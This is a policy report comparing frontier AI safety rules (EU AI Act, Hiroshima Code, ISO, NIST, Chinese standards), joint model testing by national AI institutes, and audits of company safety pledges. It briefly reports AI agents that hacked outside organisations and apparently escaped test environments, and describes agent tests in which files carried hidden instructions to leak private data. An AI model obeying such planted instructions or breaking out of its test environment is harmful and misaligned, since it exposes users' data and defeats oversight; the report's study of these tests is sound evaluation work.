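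The Hiroshima Code's requests are sensible, but it has no thresholds or deadlines. Developers should attend to the dangers it lists "as appropriate", and each jurisdiction may implement the code's actions in its own way. Some companies now publish reports on how they apply the code.

The EU AI Act turns similar aims into law. A company that offers a model with "systemic risk" in the EU must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act says little about how to do this. The safety chapter of the code of practice, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, supplies the steps:

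1. The developer writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, lists the safeguards each tier needs, and estimates when its models will reach a higher tier.
2. It finalises the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, an unredacted copy within five business days.
3. It runs lighter tests throughout development and a full risk assessment at least before release.
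4. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
5. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on it.

The Code of Practice also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Its deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health. Developers have five days to report a major cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights.

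The first step is the weak point because each developer defines its own tiers. Suppose one company treats a model as unacceptable if it helps a novice make a known pathogen, and another only if it helps an expert design a new one. A model that does only the former would fail at the first company and pass at the second. The AI Office could challenge the looser definition, but the Code sets no numerical threshold to judge it against.

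ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard for organisations that make or use AI. It requires a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and the correction of faults. Two additions from 2025 cover how to assess an AI system's impact (42005) and what certification firms must be able to do (42006). A certificate is evidence about an organisation's procedures, not about any model. If a company's procedure requires staff to test each model for weapons knowledge and the chief executive to then decide whether to release it, a certifier can confirm that both steps happened. The company could still release a dangerous model and keep its certificate if the decision met its own risk criteria.

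American guidance is also voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023. Its January 2025 draft guidance, which is more specific to frontier AI, advises developers to predict how a planned model could help attackers, decide in advance how much of this risk to accept, and protect the model against theft in proportion to the risk.

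The White House has since dealt with companies directly, and by July 2026 its officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with them (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Deadlines followed in December. Each company is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because the standards are internal, each company could meet the January deadline with a different minimum.

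China has both a broad framework and a detailed standard. A national technical committee, TC260, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the new framework refined the earlier edition's list of risks and added principles for grading them. Its contributors included government-linked technical bodies, universities, Alibaba and Huawei, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests it may become a foundation for later policy. The framework is not a law. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, China's internet regulator has kept its influence through such yearly updates instead of rushing out new binding rules.

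The detailed standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in effect since November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but Chinese regulators use such requirements when they decide whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public. Under the 2024 technical document that preceded it, reviewers had to sample at least 1,000 test questions and find at least 90% of the answers acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions.

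| | Hiroshima Code | EU Act and Code of Practice | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST guidance | Chinese framework and standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Act binding, Code voluntary | Voluntary, with certificates | Voluntary | Voluntary in form, used in approvals |
| Risk assessment | Throughout, for named dangers | Full assessment before release, lighter tests throughout | Against the company's own criteria | Recommended | Graded risks; tests before launch |
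| Capability thresholds | None | Company sets its own tiers | None | Company sets its own | No common limit on dangerous abilities |
| Outside testing | Recommended | Required, with exceptions | Certifier audits procedures | Recommended | Optional |
| Incident reporting | Share "as appropriate" | To the AI Office in 2 to 15 days | Plan for telling users | Recommended | Recommended |
| Security of weights | Secure storage, limited access | Protection against specified kinds of attacker | General controls | Protection should match the danger | Theft listed as a risk |

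The EU's text is the most demanding in every row, but even there the company decides how much danger is too much.

### Who has signed the EU's code

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. The total had fallen, but the safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models, and of these, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had signed at the start and remained on the list.

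The companies missing from the list of signatories matter more than those on it. Meta declined to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is listed. All three must still comply with the Act if they offer models in the EU, but they have to show this another way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Those benefits would attract careless companies too, so the Code is more useful as a set of promises that an outside body can check than as a sign that a company is careful.

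Meta later signed the White House commitment, which leaves the standards to each company. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the European code. Politics may therefore explain Meta's two decisions as well as the texts do, but it is unsurprising that Meta signed the easier text after refusing the harder one.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to models for testing, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. A company might pay that much to stay ahead of a rival, so the power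 to recall a model is the stronger threat.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

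Formal action nevertheless began within weeks. On 24 August the office sent its first requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A developer that gives misleading answers can be fined at this stage (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) considers it new for the Commission to say this in connection with specific incidents.

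In October it emerged that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers disagree on the answer, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

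The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, much as the Council of Europe convention does. But the Code asks signatories to manage risks during development as well. The Act's exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that a model inside another company's network was being tested in such conditions. The companies could reply that they never meant to test it there. If they won, the most detailed frontier rules in force would not cover the kind of accident that led to the first major case under them. Compliance with the Code during development would then depend largely on goodwill.

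Even so, the investigation is better evidence of progress than the list of signatories. It shows that an authority outside the United States can demand answers from the companies that build the leading models, though not yet that either company has changed how it tests its models.

### One model under several compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special care, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and nobody can yet measure danger directly. Training a model with 5×10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100 chips that each achieve 4×10¹⁴ operations per second would take a company about 145 days.

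| Rule | Threshold in operations | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (a guideline) | 10²³ | Covered; documentation and copyright duties |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Covered; full frontier duties |
| California, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Not covered |
| South Korea, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Not covered |
| New York, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Not covered |
| Hiroshima Code, ISO/IEC 42001, Chinese framework | None | Compute makes no difference |

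The model crosses the EU's main threshold on day 29. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross it, which may be before training starts. The same model reaches only half of California's threshold, so its developer would not have to publish a safety framework under the state's frontier law or report incidents to the state. No federal threshold applies. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

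If the company then improves the model with another 6×10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, the total reaches 1.1×10²⁶. California's law then covers the model, because it counts later training by the same developer. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, so two companies that train identical models can have different publication duties.

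The EU's threshold is also flexible. A developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk. This flexibility helps as training methods improve, but it makes results harder to predict, since two regulators with the same threshold could use their discretion differently.

The tenfold gap between the EU and California compute thresholds may matter little for the largest American developers, who sell in both places and whose leading models probably exceed both thresholds. It matters more for the developers just behind them, and for any treaty that tries to set a common threshold. A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations falls between the two thresholds, but it would be illegal under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because it is 50 times the draft's limit.

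### The same words for different duties

Most of these texts include "independent" assessment, but the assessor's job varies. An evaluator under the EU's Code tests a model's capabilities and safeguards. A certifier under ISO/IEC 42001 reads records and interviews staff. The auditors that American companies have promised to hire will presumably check whether each company has the controls it promised. In all three cases, a developer could truthfully say that outsiders had assessed its safety, but only the first kind of assessment would show what the model can do.

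American and Chinese officials who agree that models need safety testing may have very different tests in mind. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese standards for chatbots use it to cover political content. The risks listed in the 2024 document begin with violations of "core socialist values". A chatbot could fail the Chinese test for discussing the 1989 Tiananmen protests accurately, yet pass even if it gives competent help with a cyberattack that the test questions don't cover.

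There is some overlap. Chinese tests also look for discrimination and illegal content, and the 2.0 framework discusses loss of control and misuse for biological and chemical weapons, which the EU's Code treats as systemic risks. An agreement could start with that overlap and leave out political content, if both sides wrote down which questions it covered.

### Whether standards can converge without a treaty

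The institutions for agreeing on shared standards already exist. The American and Chinese standards bodies both belong to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, and the American body runs its secretariat. Experts there can work out how to define a test without an agreement between their presidents. World Trade Organization rules also require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, though members can depart from them for national security. The EU's Code lets signatories rely on international standards that cover its provisions, so a good ISO standard on testing frontier models could quickly take effect in Europe. The signatories of the November Paris declaration also want common technical standards.

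A developer that sells in the EU, California and South Korea would rather write one safety framework than three, and if it follows the strictest standard, it will probably satisfy the others. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template based on the EU's Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may indicate which norms will shape global expectations. The Code could therefore affect how an American company tests a model for customers in Brazil, without either country signing an agreement.

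Standards spread most easily when nobody gains by breaking them. Shipping companies accepted common container sizes in the 1960s without a treaty because an odd-sized container would not fit other companies' cranes. A common format for test results could spread in the same way. But a rule that delays a dangerous model gives developers a reason to cheat, and a technical committee cannot punish them.

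Standards bodies are also slow. The EU needed 41 months for its first applicable standard, ten months longer than the High Seas Treaty took to enter into force after states agreed on its text. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards helped make compliance with the AI Act more burdensome than expected. A code of practice can be faster. Independent experts produced the EU's in about nine months, but they had the backing of a law and a Commission that wanted a result.

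Critics also worry about who writes the standards. Committee work takes years of mostly unpaid expert time, which large companies can provide more easily than trade unions or universities. The work is also hard for outsiders to follow. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, notes that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process is. Companies know the most about how their models work, so excluding them would make the standards worse, but they may steer the text towards what they already do.

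The most serious objection is that many of these texts standardise how companies manage risk but do not measure how safe their models are. Every company could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and still choose for itself how much risk to accept. Defenders can answer that nobody yet knows which test scores would show that a model is safe enough, and that setting a pass mark too early would encourage companies to train models to pass the test. Good procedures at least leave records, which the AI Office can now demand after an accident. This is a fair defence of management standards as a first step, but it also means that adopting them should count as little evidence of restraint until some of them include results that an outsider can reproduce.

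Rival states could therefore converge on vocabulary, report formats and perhaps test methods without a treaty, which would make a later treaty easier to write and verify. They are much less likely to agree on when developers should stop. If American and Chinese testers ran the same test on the same model and accepted each other's results, that would be a stronger sign of progress than the adoption of another standard.

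## Joint model tests by national AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models, and since 2024 some of these institutes have compared their results on the same models. Their results agreed much more closely in the latest tests than in the first. The guidance they have published together covers how to run and report a test, but does not commit any member to accept another's result or act on it.

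### The network and its new name

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the network's three original subjects as AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment.

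China is not a member of the network, and neither is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese organisations formed in February 2025 as a counterpart to the institutes. Most of the ten members were already American allies or close partners, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what rivals would do.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year, so the new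 name may have made it easier for the United States to stay in the network. The new name also describes the work accurately, because the joint tests had been mainly about method from the start.

Members have since published two sets of guidance. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists eight points of agreement reached by February 2026. For example, evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report uncertainty and let others repeat their tests. The second, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), gives outside evaluators more detailed advice on tests that a computer can grade. It does not cover tests of safeguards or of how a model tends to behave, or studies of whether a model helps people do harm. It also leaves most questions about agents to other guides, though UK AISI's *International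 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises more work on those questions.

### From school mathematics to agents

| Exercise | Institutes | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | One model on academic knowledge, invented answers and languages |
| Languages, 2025 | All members except the US | Two models, more than 6,000 prompts, ten languages |
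| Agents, 2025 | All members except the US | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking puzzles |
| Data leaks, January 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three agents in 11 workplace scenarios |
| Data leaks, June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three agents in 12 workplace scenarios |

The pilot used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One of its tests, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems with a single right answer, so the results should have been easy to reproduce. But Singapore scored the model at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%, so Singapore recorded almost three times as many errors. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the institutes traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the answer from the model's text and how much reasoning the model could write out. Singapore's corrected score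 was 96.2%.

The second exercise moved to safeguards, where answers are harder to grade. Its report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), covers two open-weight models. The institutes had both people and another AI model grade the responses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the human and AI grades differed materially in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

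The third exercise, published in July 2025, is the largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks, which the institutes translated from English into eight languages. Some tasks asked an agent to do something harmful, such as obtain a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. An agent passed by refusing the first kind of task and ignoring the hidden instruction in the second.

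The larger agent passed 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. In the second exercise, which used ordinary conversations, some pass rates had reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the lower pass rates for agents are only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

Singapore ran all the main fraud and leakage tests, and the other institutes translated tasks and graded the results. This part of the exercise therefore shows that nine institutes can share work, but not that they would reach the same scores if each ran the tests itself.

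In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. The United States did not take part, but the exercise used its code for 40 of the puzzles. The network's 2026 guide also draws heavily on a draft from the American standards agency, so the United States has contributed more than the lists of participants show.

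### The same agents in two laboratories

Singapore and South Korea then tested whether two institutes could get the same result independently. They agreed on scenarios, agents and a grading model, but each built its own test environment. In one scenario, an agent had to welcome new employees without passing on the passwords and health information in the files it was using.

In the first round, the two institutes ranked the agents in the same order but gave them very different scores. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best agent did everything correctly and safely in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of South Korea's. It attributes the differences to the set-up and to the software that connected each model to its tools.

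The second round, with different agents and revised scenarios, came much closer. Each institute contributed six scenarios, and both ran all twelve. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every condition for correctness and safety, as reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026).

| Scenarios and agent | Singapore's result | South Korea's result |
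|---|---|---|
| Singapore's scenarios, Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's scenarios, Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's scenarios, Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's scenarios, Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's scenarios, Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's scenarios, Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are within five percentage points. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where almost all of the gap comes from how often the agent finished the job correctly. The agent met every safety condition in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98% of South Korea's.

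Part of the remaining difference on South Korea's scenarios comes from which runs were counted. Singapore excluded 17 runs that reached its step limit, while South Korea had none to exclude. If those 17 runs count as failures, the institutes' totals are identical for Model A (12 successes in 60 runs) and differ by one run for each of the other two models.

Disagreements can also cancel out in the totals. In one of the two employee-onboarding scenarios, Model C had a perfect record in eight of ten runs in South Korea but in no more than four of ten in Singapore. Yet the two countries' overall scores for the model on Singapore's scenarios differed by only about three points. A regulator interested in one danger, such as leaked passwords, could therefore not assume from close overall scores that the two countries' results closely agreed on that danger.

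### Why the same test gives different results

Settings can affect one model and not another. One setting in the hacking tests was "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on 79 of the puzzles by 39% but hardly changed the other model's success. Doubling the amount of text a model could process made almost no difference to either. Even at a temperature of zero, a model's answers can vary because of how the company running it groups requests. NAAIMES warns that two companies may offer the same model with materially different capabilities.

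Faults in the test can look like weaknesses in the model. The instructions for one hacking puzzle gave the agents the wrong name for a file they had to open, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, but a country that treated the scores as the upper limit of the models' hacking ability would have underestimated it.

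Translation can make an agent look safer than it is. Canada's institute found that agents often could not operate tools translated into Farsi, so they only partly carried out harmful tasks that they completed in English. The institute expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The choice of grader affects results as much as the test settings do. In the 2025 agent exercise, one grading model's verdicts differed from those of human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23% to 41%. Some of these differences were over what counts as harm. If an agent started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, human graders usually failed it because it had started, while a grading model might pass it because the task was unfinished.

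Singapore and South Korea reduced this problem by asking narrower questions. They asked whether an email disclosed an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". In the second round, people who checked a tenth of the runs agreed with the grading model on 99.3% of conditions in Singapore and 95.6% in South Korea. In the first round, they had disagreed with the model on 18% of the safety conditions. However, narrow questions miss any leak that the test designers did not think of.

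Even with clear questions, the institutes had to decide how to score an agent that never reached the risky step. In one run, an agent read only the titles of some reports, not the text that contained the secrets. The grading model rated the run safe, but the human checker said it had not tested the agent's ability to remove secrets. Counting such runs as safe would give agents better safety scores for being incompetent.

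A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so standardising everything would not solve the problem. NAAIMES recommends always using the same scoring rules but adapting the prompts when the aim is to find out the most a model can do. Two careful institutes could follow this advice and still report different scores if one is better at drawing out the model's abilities.

### When one country could rely on another's result

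How closely two institutes' results need to agree depends on the decision. Suppose Singapore and South Korea both banned any agent that behaved perfectly in fewer than half of its runs. On Singapore's scenarios, Singapore would have approved Model B, which it scored at 58%, while South Korea would have banned it after scoring it at 35%. In the other five comparisons, both would have reached the same decision even if their scores had been ten points further apart.

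If two countries knew that their results never differed by more than five points, each could accept the other's scores below 45% or above 55% and repeat only the tests in between. If the gap could be as large as 25 points, they would have to repeat every test with a score between 25% and 75%. The evidence so far supports the wider margin, because one of the six gaps was 23 points.

Two institutes can also agree on a wrong result. Singapore and South Korea used the same grading model, so any mistake it made consistently would appear in both sets of scores. Small samples can mislead too. An agent that fails in all 60 runs could still have a true success rate of almost 5%, which may be too high if the task is helping to make a biological weapon.

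Countries can reasonably accept another country's finding that a model has a dangerous ability more readily than a finding that it lacks one. If an agent breaks into a test server and the testers have ruled out a loophole, the agent is capable of the break-in, but an agent may fail only because of a poor prompt or a missing file.

Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept chemical safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories follow agreed methods and good practice, which government inspectors check. The AI network has started to agree on methods, but its guidance does not provide for members to inspect each other's work.

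According to UK AISI, Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible but to withhold details such as test questions about biological weapons. That is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the tests that matter most. To check each other's results, institutes would have to share those questions privately or send staff to watch each other's tests.

Relying on each other's tests would help smaller members most, since few countries can afford to test every new model. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposed joint funding for members that lack the resources to take part in working groups.

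### Testing before release

Most of the network's exercises could not have shown whether a developer would hold back a dangerous model, because they tested models that were already available. After the pilot, the network also usually withheld the models' names. Seah and colleagues state that they were more concerned with improving the test methods than with the results.

The American and British institutes have come closer to testing restraint. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, looking at biology, hacking and software development. Giving two governments early access to a model takes more trust than comparing scores on a publicly available one. But the companies took part voluntarily, neither institute had the power to stop a release, and both models were released.

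The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since made its own agreements with developers. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that these support testing before release, with a focus on national security. The agreements give the US government information, but other members of the network benefit only if the government or the companies share the results. A published case of a developer delaying or changing a model because of a foreign institute's findings would be much stronger evidence of restraint than another joint exercise.

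American and Chinese institutes could each download the same open-weight model, run an agreed set of harmless tasks and compare scores, as Singapore and South Korea did. No company would have to reveal secrets, and each side would learn whether it could reproduce the other's results. Without reproducible tests, neither government could check the other's claim that a model was safe. The exercise would not show whether either government would delay its own best model.

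## Audits of whether AI safety commitments were kept

Outside researchers have begun to check whether AI companies keep the safety promises they make to governments. They can usually tell whether a company published a promised document and how firmly it worded its commitments. But most of their evidence is what companies choose to disclose, so they can rarely tell whether a promise changed a decision about a dangerous model. Governments' own promises at the AI summits have received much less scrutiny.

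### Who published a framework

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are unusually easy to check because they include a deadline. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). A safety framework is a policy that sets thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explains how the company would stay below them. Each signatory also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

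*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the Frontier AI Safety Commitments' sixteen original signatories, which include most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) in China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists 20 in all.

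By December 2025, twelve of the 20 had published a framework and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are harder to classify because IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The rate of 60% overstates what the commitments achieved. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, an American start-up, had all published frameworks before they signed, although Google DeepMind did so only days before the summit and may have had it in mind. Of the remaining 16 signatories, eight published one. Several of them, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, did so in early February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. This timing is fairly good evidence that the deadline made some companies act sooner.

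Companies that missed the February 2025 deadline faced no consequences. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months later, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers and is produced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI.

### What the frameworks promise

A company can keep the Seoul promise by publishing a framework that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how much each of the twelve frameworks commits its company to do. They work or formerly worked at SaferAI, a research non-profit, and drew their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider"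 scored lower than "we will".

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A better comparison is the 54% that a company would score by copying the best existing commitment on every criterion, which is three times the median.

Scores on individual criteria are more informative than the totals. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But no company scored above 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and all twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A framework can therefore describe in detail who decides whether to release a model without specifying what would lead them to decide against it.

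California's frontier AI law now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own safety framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to word them vaguely, since it would be hard to fine a company for continuing development if it had said only that it "may consider" pausing.

Stelling and colleagues also describe how xAI broke a promise outright. In its framework, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Grok 4 also exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

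### Pledges to pause that depend on rivals

Companies have strengthened their frameworks in some ways since Seoul. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. Meta's now covers loss of control, and Anthropic has committed to outside audits.

However, the most important promise, to stop if a model is too dangerous, has become weaker. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic used to commit to a unilateral pause, but under the third version of its framework, released in February 2026, it would only consider one, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. Axios' *AI companies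 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the changes as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

The best defence of a conditional pledge is that a company which pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Conditional restraint can even sustain cooperation in the repeated games described earlier, but there the players have to restrain themselves first and can observe each other's conduct. If four companies each promise to pause unless a comparable rival carries on, and a fifth ignores the danger, all four can continue without breaking their word. A company can also mistake a rival's secrecy for recklessness, or pretend to believe the rival is reckless.

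In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each statement is conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under verifiable terms. None of the statements defines what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so auditors cannot assess compliance until an agreement does.

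Some revisions are reasonable, because a threshold set in 2023 may not suit the models of 2026. Stelling and colleagues object that companies often change their frameworks without logging or justifying the changes. Outsiders then can't tell whether a change reflects better understanding or a weaker commitment.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than promises, with 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven experts in AI research and policy, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Five of the nine companies also answered a survey from the institute. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

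| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Reported under the Hiroshima Code | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 0.65 (F) |
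| DeepSeek | No | No | No | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | 0.33 (F) |

Signing the Seoul commitments is a weak predictor of the overall score. The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but Mistral came last despite signing both the Seoul commitments and the EU's full code of practice. The gap is larger for reporting under the Hiroshima Code, with the three companies that reported averaging 2.32 and the other six 0.75.

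This comparison is partly circular, because the index counts signing the Seoul commitments and reporting under the Hiroshima Code among its indicators. Two more indicators reward agreement with the institute itself, by giving companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. Because the index covers nine companies and has no fixed weights, nobody can say how much these choices affect the comparison.

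Small changes in the grades also mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in this edition, but its score was only 0.02 below the C+ boundary, and one passage of the report still lists its grade as a C+. The large gaps are more credible. In the domain on preparing for extreme risks from future systems, no company scored above a D+, and six of the nine failed.

The index is better evidence of how careful companies appear to be than of whether they keep their commitments. A company can receive a failing grade without having broken a promise. DeepSeek, for example, made no commitments in Seoul.

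### The White House promises of 2023

Wang and colleagues come closer to auditing promises. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. One indicator is whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The whole team settled disagreements.

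The sixteen companies satisfied an average of 53% of the indicators, ranging from 25 of 30 (83%) for OpenAI to four (13%) for Apple. They did worst on protecting their model weights and best on marking AI-generated audio and images, where they averaged 92%. But half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and many of these got full marks even though the commitment did not apply to them. The other eight averaged 84%.

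The seven companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. The same selection problem complicates the study of treaties, and the audit cannot solve it because it does not compare companies' conduct before and after they signed.

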